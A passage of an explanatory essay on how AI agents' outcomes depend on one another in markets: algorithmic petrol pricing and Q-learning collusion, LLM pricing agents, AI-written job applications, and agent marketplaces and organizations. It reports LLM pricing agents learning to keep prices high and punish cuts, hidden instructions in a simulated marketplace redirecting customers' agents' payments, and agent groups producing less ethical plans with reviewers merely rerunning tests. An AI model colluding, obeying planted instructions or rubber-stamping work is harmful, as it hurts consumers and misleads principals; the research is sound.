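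This seems to conflict with the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, in which agents readily joined the majority, but those agents knew only what the others favoured. A greater worry is that real agents' hints may not be private at all, since agents that share a model and read the same news may all decide to sell at once.

Financial authorities have focused on this possibility. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 governments, listed market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that authorities were still at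 an early stage in monitoring AI adoption and lacked much of the data they needed. These warnings describe a possible mechanism, and authorities have not yet measured how alike AI traders are.

The 2010 remedies would help less against this kind of correlation. A pause breaks a chain of reactions, but agents that reached the same conclusion from the same news will still hold it five seconds later and all send sell orders to the reopening auction. On 6 May the price recovered after the pause because enough traders thought it was too low and were willing to buy.

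## Pricing software used by competing sellers

Two petrol stations on the same road each set their own price, unlike traders in the E-mini, who all faced the same one. Each station's earnings still depend on the other's price, because drivers go where petrol is cheaper. Many sellers now use software that tracks rivals' prices and adjusts their own within minutes. Such software might keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers, and the best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations.

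### Finding out who used the software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes almost immediately to a public authority, and websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. Trade publications suggest that pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The records don't show which stations used it, so the economists looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly.

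Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), a draft with the same title, identifies adopters by tracking how often each station's price changes, how large the changes are, and how long the station takes to react to a rival. A statistical test picks the week in which each measure shifted most sharply. A station counts as an adopter if at least two of the three measures shifted within four weeks of each other. The draft finds 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. According to two of the co-authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), the final version uses four measures, including reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather, and counts about a fifth of stations as adopters.

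Well-run stations might be more likely both to buy the software and to earn more, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can encourage adoption by training staff and subsidising equipment, and conditions at a single station are unlikely to influence its decision to do so. This approach would fail if a brand made another change to its pricing policy at the same time.

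The draft gives these changes in the average margin, which is the price minus tax and wholesale cost. The margin was about 8.3 cents a litre without the software. The last column shows the 95 per cent range implied by the draft's standard errors.

| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin, cents per litre | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
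| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

Only the last change is statistically significant. It is a rise of about 38 per cent, and the average price rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. The published article reports the same pattern for postcodes with two or three stations, where margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

The size of the rise is less certain than the pattern. A 2020 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues put it at 28 per cent, while Clark and Ershov give almost 40 per cent for the final version. In the 2021 draft, both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, so the estimate is based on few places.

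### A test of separability

If a station's margin depended only on its own software, adopting the software would raise that margin by the same amount whether or not the station across the road had adopted. The comparison in the table also tests a weaker claim, that the effects of the two stations' adoptions add up, like the costs in Davis and Whinston's separable case. Suppose the software adds one fixed amount to the adopter's margin and another, positive or negative, to its neighbour's. The second adoption would then change the average margin in the postcode by as much as the first, so two adopters would have twice the effect of one.

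The estimates, 3.2 and −0.8 cents, don't fit. A rough calculation that treats them as independent puts the mismatch at about 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in fifty. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence against adding up.

It also means that an owner's best decision depends on the neighbour. If the software raises margins only when both stations have it, it is worth buying only for an owner whose neighbour already has it. Because both the result and the best action depend on the neighbour, the situation is non-separable.

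### Learning to punish a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) may help explain why it would take two programs to raise a margin. In its simulated market, programs set prices against each other using Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation and updates it as results come in.

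In the basic version, two sellers each use a program that chooses from 15 prices. The program's input is both sellers' prices from the previous period, so there are 225 possible situations. It keeps a score for each price in each situation, 3,375 in all. In most periods it picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random, less and less often over time. After each choice, it moves the score for that price in that situation towards the profit it just earned plus 95 per cent of the best score in the new situation. The programs start with no information about the market, can't communicate, and have no instructions to cooperate.

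The simulated market has a known demand formula, from which one can work out what each seller stands to gain. Making a unit costs 1. With 100 potential customers, the profits per period are:

| Prices | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither gains by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive outcome. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts to 1.66, it gains 7.5 in that period. If both then charge 1.47 for just one period before returning to 1.92, the seller that made the cut loses 11.4 in that period. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth about 10.8, so the cut loses money overall.

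The programs learn this by trial and error, roughly as follows. While prices are still partly random, one program sometimes cuts its price, and the other learns which reply earns most. Staying at 1.92 when the rival charges 1.66 is unprofitable, so the second program's score for replying with a lower price rises. The first program's score for cutting then falls, because that score includes profits earned after the cut. The reply that the second program learned to protect its own profits therefore also deters the first from cutting.

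After training, the programs made between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and prices then gradually rose again. Collusion weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

High prices alone don't prove that punishment is responsible, since programs might also charge too much because they have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues tested this by making their programs value next period's profit at only 35 per cent of this period's, and the gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. This is probably because, on the figures above, even a permanent return to 1.47 would then cost the cutter only about 6, less than the 7.5 it gains. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish anybody, also earned only slightly more than competitive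 profits. Programs that had just learned badly would have no reason to respond in this way.

The speed of the reply matters too. If the rival took three periods to notice the price cut, the seller that made it would gain about 21 before any punishment, and a single period at 1.47 would no longer be enough to deter the cut. Clark and Ershov expect fast software to help sellers keep prices up for the same reason.

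The German stations behaved much as this account predicts. Where both stations in a two-station postcode had adopted the software, the chance that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Responses to price increases showed no similar rise. In two-station postcodes without the software, the station that usually charged more undercut the other on about one day in ten. This practically stopped once both stations had adopted the software.

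The gardeners at the well lost by choosing separately. The sellers here also choose separately, but they respond so quickly to each other's prices that their prices end up close to what they would have chosen together, and drivers pay more.

### Doubts about the simulations and the petrol data

The most common objection to the simulations is that learning takes too long. With settings in the middle of the range Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods before their behavior stabilized. If a period lasted five minutes, this would take eight years, and the seller would often charge random prices early on. Calvano and colleagues reply that they chose a slow method to see what programs eventually learn, and that prices begin to rise long before that point. They still describe the time scale as an open issue.

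In the draft, Assad and colleagues compare the slow learning in the simulations with their own data, where margins in postcodes in which both stations adopted rose by 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 in the next six and 3.9 after a year. The parallel is weak because a typical station whose price changes became more frequent went from six changes a day to nine, and at nine a day, 850,000 changes would take over 250 years. If the stations' programs did learn to punish, they must have used a faster method or trained on old data first.

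The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. In the basic version, demand never changes unexpectedly, and both programs have accurate data on every price. Calvano and colleagues still found high prices when they added random changes in demand and differences between the sellers. However, Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker show in a theoretical model that better demand forecasts can make cooperation harder, because a seller who can predict a busy day has more to gain from cutting its price on that day. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether better software raises prices.

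Several other explanations might account for the petrol data:

- The software may simply have forecast demand or wholesale costs better. In that case a station without nearby rivals should have gained too, and the average gain for these stations was close to zero. But the range for lone stations, from −0.7 to +1.3 cents, includes the 0.9 cents that adopters with rivals gained, so the draft's comparison with lone stations is weaker than it looks. The two-station comparison is stronger evidence.
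- The programs may have failed to learn to compete. Margins should then have been high from the start and perhaps fallen later, but they rose over time.
- One fast program may raise everyone's prices without any punishment. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay argue that this can happen if only one firm has better technology. A slower seller that expects the faster one to undercut every price has little reason to cut its own.

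Assad and colleagues tested the last explanation by looking at stations that had not adopted the software but whose only rival had, and found no significant change in their margins. This is evidence against the version in which only one seller has a fast program. But in Brown and MacKay's model, prices can also be high without punishment when all firms have fast programs, and the test doesn't cover that case. The distinction hardly matters for separability, since either way a station's margin depends on how its rival's program reacts.

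The evidence is also uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows which stations used which software. A trade magazine wrote in December 2017 that a program by the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since that summer, and Harrington (2024) states that it was widely adopted there, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. A station might also look like an adopter only because its rival had become quicker and it had to keep up. If this were common, it would be surprising that only one station ever met the test for adoption in 390 of the two-station postcodes. If two stations bought the same program, part of the effect could come from the supplier rather than from two separate programs reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov have called for a census of petrol-pricing software partly to settle this.

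### Language models that set prices

Language models largely avoid the problem of training time because they are already trained on vast amounts of text, and a seller can set one up with a paragraph of plain English. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested pairs of these models in the same market that Calvano and colleagues used, but for only 300 periods.

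Each model set prices for one firm. It received the firm's cost per unit, along with both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It could also write notes about its plans to read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise the firm's long-run profit. They didn't hint at cooperation or retaliation, and the model wasn't told that its competitor was a program.

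In their main experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4, Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the model should avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the second added that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. A firm's owner could easily regard the two versions as the same order, and GPT-4 had the information about lower prices even when the instructions left it out.

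A wish to avoid price wars may be one reason for the high prices. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the models' notes. Of these, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, they restarted the simulations at early points and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues call the concern a contributing factor. It can hardly be the whole explanation, since price wars came up in fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000. The models also lowered their prices after a competitor's cut, and this response faded over several periods, much as it did with the Q-learning programs.

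Good human managers may do something similar. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills preferred to undercut and overestimated how much they would gain. If so, a language model may simply give every small shop the restraint that only its better-managed competitors used to have.

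The revised version of August 2026 repeats the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, and the results still hold. They also hold with random noise, unequal demand and firms that use different kinds of pricing program. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided the products between them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses the result of Fish and colleagues and points out that the older programs needed long training and were easy for competitors to exploit.

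These experiments show that the result doesn't depend on one outdated model, but not how often it happens in practice. A real shop faces customers who change their habits and new competitors who have no stake in the old price, and its owner may override the program. Still, according to Fish and colleagues, several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that firms with AI pricing raised their markups faster than others, though those firms may differ from the rest in other ways.

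### When each seller acts alone

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements between sellers but not high prices as such. If two sellers install pricing software independently, their prices can go up without any agreement between them. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting the software unilaterally would not violate most countries' competition statutes. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law can't solve the problem, because software can raise prices even when firms don't collude. They propose rules about when and how firms set prices.

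The law focuses on communication because it is hard to prove that high prices come from collusion, and because people's pricing rules are in their heads. Since a program's rules are in its code, some economists, including Joseph Harrington and Emilio Calvano, have suggested banning particular rules instead, according to Clark and Ershov. An authority could also test a program in a simulated market before a firm uses it, and flag it if it punishes price cuts.

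Such a test has to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, which is difficult because a shop that matches a rival's lower price is also doing what competition authorities want. A rule that stopped programs from reacting to rivals' prices would avoid the problem, and it might work, since programs without memory earned low profits in the simulations. But it would also prevent a station from matching a nearby rival's genuinely low price. With language models, there may be no written rule to inspect, only an instruction to make money and a model that nobody fully understands. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the criminal antitrust section of the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark implies that firms are expected to understand their software, but it doesn't make it illegal for two programs that follow their instructions to reach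 a high price separately.

Authorities have had more success when the sellers share a supplier. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues describe a case that Australia's competition regulator brought in 2014 against Informed Sources, a service that gave petrol retailers each other's prices almost in real time. The regulator alleged that retailers used it to propose price rises, watch the response and withdraw them if competitors didn't follow. The parties settled in December 2015.

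The best-known American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, claiming landlords used the software to coordinate on higher rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states also sued, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, which it used in its recommendations to all of them. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, the software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any such data used to train it must be at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

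California and New York adopted laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, bans pressuring anyone to follow the prices it recommends, and makes it easier to bring such cases to court. New York's bars landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that pools several landlords' data. Both laws, like the RealPage settlement, deal with programs or data that sellers share. None of the three would cover two petrol stations that buy different programs, each tracking only the other station's posted prices.

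## Job applications written with AI

In German postcodes with two petrol stations, pricing software raised margins only where both stations had it. Writing software, by contrast, tends to help job seekers more when their rivals lack it, because a well-written application helps most when the others are worse. Economists have measured the effects of writing help when some applicants have it and in a market where anyone can get it.

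### A trial of writing help

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a randomised trial on a large online market for remote work such as design, writing and programming. The trial covered 480,948 people who registered between 8 June and 14 July 2021. A random half had a writing assistant that underlined likely errors and suggested corrections as they wrote the profile that serves as their CV. The assistant couldn't compose text, so it was much weaker than later chatbots.

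Many newcomers never finished registering, so the main comparison covers 194,700 people with approved, non-empty profiles. Profiles written with help had about 5 per cent fewer errors. In their first month, 3.34 per cent of the people with help found work, compared with 3.09 per cent of the others, a rise of 8 per cent (95 per cent range: 3 to 13). People with help didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the difference must come from how employers reacted to their profiles.

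Wiles and colleagues tested whether the writing help had misled employers. If good writing is a sign of ability, software that corrects errors should lead employers to hire worse workers and be less satisfied with them. If good writing only makes ability easier to see, employers should be as satisfied as before. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.56 out of 10 for hired workers who had help and 8.63 for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

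This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about 7 per cent of the hired workers in the first group got their job because of the help. The average therefore mostly describes people whom employers would have hired anyway. The two averages are consistent with a rating of about 7.6 for the extra hires. Wiles and colleagues calculate that the extra hires were unlikely to be worse by a full standard deviation, or 2.4 points, but a gap of one point is quite possible.

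### Ten applicants for one post

Suppose ten equally good people apply for one post. The employer's choice is like a lottery in which an ordinary letter is one ticket and a letter polished with AI is two. Each person's chance then depends on how many of the ten use AI:

| Applicants using AI | Chance for each user | Chance for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 13% | 7% |
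| 9 | 11% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

The first applicant to use AI nearly doubles her chance. Once all ten use it, each is back at 10 per cent, because there is still only one post and an applicant's chance depends on how her letter compares with the other nine. Anyone who then gave it up would cut her own chance from 10 to 5 per cent. Using AI is the better choice whatever the others do, just as the faster pump was for the gardeners when they had two settings. If each applicant has to pay a fee or spend an hour on it, all ten end up worse off than if nobody had it.

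Suppose a researcher gives AI to five of the ten applicants, chosen at random, and those five have twice the chance of the others, 13 per cent against 7. The measurement is correct, but it doesn't show that giving AI to all ten would double anyone's chance.

### Interference between experimental subjects

Interference occurs when the treatment one experimental subject receives affects another subject's outcome. People usually interpret randomised trials by assuming that there is no interference, and so that outcomes are separable. The untreated group then shows what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. In the lottery, the five people without AI have a 7 per cent chance, but they would have had 10 per cent if nobody had used AI, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the benefit. Interference can also hide a benefit. If vaccinated people stop infecting the unvaccinated,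 both groups stay healthier, and comparing them understates how useful the vaccine is.

Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that people with and without help competed in the same market, and that their results describe only "a partial equilibrium". About 240 more people with help found work than would have at the other group's rate. Without the help, the employers who hired those 240 would have hired someone else or left the job unfilled. If all these jobs had otherwise gone to newcomers in the trial, the help would have raised its users' chances by only 4 per cent, and giving it to everybody would not have helped more of them find work.

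More likely, some of the jobs would have gone to established workers, who were not in the trial. Wiles and colleagues expect these workers' losses to be small, and perhaps even welcome, because newcomers have trouble getting a first job. That is a reasonable view of who should get the work, but it leaves open what would happen if established workers used the same assistant.

Testing an AI assistant on one user at a time works for tasks such as translating a letter or finding a mistake in a tax return, where the result hardly depends on what other people's assistants do. When the user is applying for a job or bidding for a flat, part of the measured gain may be another person's loss. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising whole groups, for instance by helping every job seeker in some towns and none in others. Bruno Crépon and co-authors used a design of this kind in 2013 to test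 whether job-market programmes take jobs from people outside them. Randomising groups is harder on a global website, where everybody competes in a single market.

### What a tailored letter used to tell employers

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a global site for short remote jobs where applicants send a price and a brief letter. They used 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small programming jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT midway through this period, in November 2022. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a letter from the job post and the member's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

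Galdin and Silbert used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to measure how well each letter fitted the job, grading it from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the post and understood its goal. The other four were general, covering things like grammar and relevant experience. The five specific grades counted double, but they dropped to zero if the letter was almost entirely copied from another by the same applicant. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the difference between the model's grades and a human reader's was no larger than the difference between two human readers' grades.

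Before ChatGPT, letters scored 5.2 on average, and employers paid attention to their quality. A letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as asking $26 less, when the average asking price was $149. The letter was useful to employers only as evidence of effort. The same applicant scored higher on applications they spent longer on, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This fits the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, in which a signal is informative because it takes capable people less effort to produce. A good programmer can quickly see what a job involves, so she needs little time to write a specific letter.

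Letters written with the site's button had an average score of 11.9. By the spring of 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only about $15 to employers, and a letter's quality no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The time an applicant spent still predicted this, but employers can't observe it. Among letters written with the button, those that took longer scored lower.

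To estimate how this affects who gets work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without information from letters. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they also lost work when employers gave more weight to price. Galdin and Silbert note that the direction of the change follows from the model and that only its size is a new finding.

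The size of these changes in hiring is uncertain because nobody observed them. The model estimates each worker's ability from the price they asked and the time they spent. In the model, letters have become worthless, but employers in 2024 still gave them some weight.

The lottery shows how such losses can occur alongside the gains in the trial. Suppose two of the ten applicants are more able than the rest, and their specific letters give them four tickets each, while the others get one. Each of the two then has a 25 per cent chance, and each of the other eight has 6 per cent. If one of the eight gets an AI that writes equally specific letters, her chance rises to 21 per cent. If everyone gets it, each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance, and the chance that the employer hires one of the two most able falls from a half to a fifth. A trial that gave AI only to that one applicant would measure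 her large gain but not this fall, which is the main effect.

### Gains and losses in the same market

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com affected individual workers and the market as a whole. Only some membership plans included the tool, so they could compare workers with and without it before and after its launch. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 per cent, although this estimate is fragile. They found no evidence that total interviews, hires or wages changed. If both findings are right, workers with the tool gained at the expense of those without it.

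The link between tailored letters and replies from employers also weakened by 52 per cent, even for letters written without the button. People who still wrote every letter by hand benefited less from doing so, because employers could no longer tell who had written a letter. This is interference too, so workers without the button don't show what the market would have been like if the site had never introduced it.

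### More applications and new ways of screening

AI has also made it easier to apply. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs, so an application's chance of success fell by more than half. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, since more people were also applying. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that applications had risen 45 per cent in a year, according to a New York Times article that Cui and colleagues cite. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* mentions employers who have to sort through 250 or more candidates for a single post.

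This growth can lead to more growth, because when each application is less likely to succeed, job seekers have a reason to send more, which lowers everyone else's chances. Employers don't read more applications in proportion to the number they receive. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards.

On Freelancer.com, employers responded by relying more on work history. The link between replies and a worker's reputation score became 22 per cent stronger, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this shift. In its model, applicants with equal records differ in how easily they can embellish the rest of an application. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule for society approaches one based only on the record. Qian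 and Yu propose that employers take applicants with strong records directly and let some of the others compete on what they report about themselves.

Other employers could test people directly. In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Live interviews and tests would also help, at least for jobs valuable enough to justify the time.

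Many employers now also use AI to read applications. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge letters written by eleven models, using ten job descriptions and fifty candidates for each. The judges consistently preferred letters from certain models, regardless of how qualified the candidate was, and tended to favour letters they had written themselves. Some writing tools are therefore a better choice with almost any employer, but an applicant's best tool also depends on which model the employer uses, and applicants usually can't find that out. The experiment involved only AI models, so it doesn't show how often real applicants lose a job this way.

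### Who benefits from easier writing

Part of the change is probably good. Over 80 per cent of the people in the 2021 trial lived in countries where English is not the native language, and the assistant corrected more errors for them than for native speakers. Software that stops an employer from rejecting a good programmer for clumsy English helps them both. These gains needn't cancel out when everybody has the software, even if the number of jobs stays the same, because employers hire better people.

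*Labor market signals*, a newer paper from 2026, reports less encouraging results for individual applicants. In two field experiments with cover letters, language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

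The overall losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation are small. Workers as a group lose 4 per cent of what they gain from the market, even after counting the time they save by writing fewer letters by hand. Employers gain slightly, because lower pay more than makes up for less able workers. The total falls by about 1 per cent, so the main effect is on who gets the jobs, which benefits less able workers.

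Applicants can also still improve their chances by editing the draft. Cui and colleagues found that most people submitted the AI-written letter almost unchanged, but that a given applicant was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing.

Galdin and Silbert expect language models to be most useful where applicants write to inform employers rather than to outdo each other. In a less crowded market, a job seeker might use one to explain what kind of work she wants. If she says she can work only in the evenings, that helps an employer with evening shifts to fill, even when every other applicant states their hours too.

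## AI agents that share a marketplace or a message board

AI tools that write job applications don't interact with one another, and applicants affect each other only because employers compare their letters. Researchers and AI companies have also studied agents that interact directly, by bargaining, working on a joint project or posting on the same forum. Most of this evidence comes from simulations and small experiments.

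### Ordering dinner through an agent

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which every fictional customer and business has an AI agent. One customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for restaurants, writes to some of them, receives offers from their agents and pays for one. The order is worth twice its usual price to her if it includes everything she asked for, and nothing otherwise. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

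When the agents received a list of the three best matches, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and most models got worse as the search returned more results. Going from three results to a hundred lowered the customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found.

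In the market that Bansal and colleagues designed, one customer's agent could hardly affect another customer. They generated the orders so that no customer's order was contained in another's, and each restaurant's record listed its menu and amenities but not how many tables it had. The customers' outcomes were therefore close to separable, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 40 agents want the same 20 tables.

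The businesses' outcomes, by contrast, depended heavily on one another. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested accepted the first offer it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely accepted the third. A restaurant's sales therefore depend on whether its agent answers before its rivals' agents do, and better food or lower prices help little unless its offer arrives first. Bansal and colleagues expect an arms race for speed, like the one between trading firms.

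GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for the top of the list when they chose from search results. They might therefore compare offers properly if a marketplace held the offers for a few seconds and delivered them together, as a batch auction does with orders.

It is less clear how much the habit hurts customers. The test with the list used three identical businesses. If the offers also came from identical businesses, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one, and it might have waited if it had reason to expect a better offer. The losses from longer search results suggest that the habit does some harm, but confusion could also explain them.

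A business could also take sales from its rivals by deceiving the customers' agents. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put invented awards, false reviews or hidden instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to these tactics, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the business that used them. An honest business's income therefore depends on what its rivals write and on which model its customers use. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

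### Bargaining with colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on people's behalf, though the stakes were small. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers and haggled on the office chat system, and no human approved the deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

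Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, without real exchanges. In two of the four versions, all agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when the seller's agent was Opus and for $38 when it was Haiku. Across all 782 deals, which had a median price of $12, Anthropic estimates that sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more for the same item and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less.

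Adding the two effects, as Anthropic's estimate does, gives the change in an item's price compared with a sale between two Opus agents:

| | Opus buys | Haiku buys |
|---|---|---|
| Opus sells | $0 | +$2.45 |
| Haiku sells | −$2.68 | −$0.23 |

A seller's result depends on the buyer's model, so it isn't separable. Her choice of model is separable, because Opus gets her about $2.70 more than Haiku whichever model the buyer has. The buyer also does better with Opus whichever model the seller has. But if both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price goes up by only 23 cents. If Opus cost each side an extra dollar per deal, both would pay for it, and together they would be $2 worse off with the price almost unchanged.

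This changes if stronger agents also find trades that weaker ones miss. In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku, but Haiku users may otherwise have made some of those deals. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, with 186 in the real, all-Opus market and an average of 199 in the other three. This is no evidence that weaker agents reduced trade overall, although one of the other three markets was also all Opus.

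The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Someone whose agent bargains badly may therefore have no reason to replace it. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues; strangers and companies would probably be less forgiving.

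### When the price doesn't settle

In large markets, people often don't need to think about one another. Once the price of tomatoes has settled, a shopper's best choice depends on that price and not on any particular seller or other shopper. Laboratory markets with human traders usually reach such a price quickly.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated some classic market experiments using AI agents in place of people. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both propose prices and trade when they agree. Prices approached the equilibrium more slowly than in human markets or didn't reach it at all, and the traders as a group gained less. Behaviour also varied a lot between model families and between buyers and sellers.

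While the price is still changing, a delegate has to guess what the other agents will bid next, and a good guess depends on which models those agents run on. A market of AI agents could therefore be non-separable for longer than a market of people. That would be a disadvantage of delegation in a setting where people usually manage well, though better models or simple bidding instructions might remove it.

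### Groups of agents with one client

Agents can affect one another's conduct even when they all work for the same principal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared groups of agents with a single agent on twelve tasks. Ten were consulting briefs based on large enforcement actions by US federal agencies. One brief asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had sought to raise its profits through discriminatory lending, and settled for more than $300 million. The other two tasks were to program a news recommender for a site where false articles attract more views, and a rule for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient costs eight times as much as sending them home.

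In the consulting tasks, agents with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern emailed each other and produced one proposal. The single agent had the same brief and a list of the same roles, and had to imagine their discussion. An AI judge scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, with the ethics score based on the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the programming tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished software and counted views, costs, false articles and missed sepsis cases. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the group's score minus the single agent's:

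| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting briefs | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better for the client and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused the consulting briefs more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the groups' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

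Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. A manager agent split the task into parts, and an agent assigned only a financial projection didn't consider who might get hurt. When some agents did raise ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the programming tasks, agents whose job was to review others' work mostly ran the existing tests and approved it.

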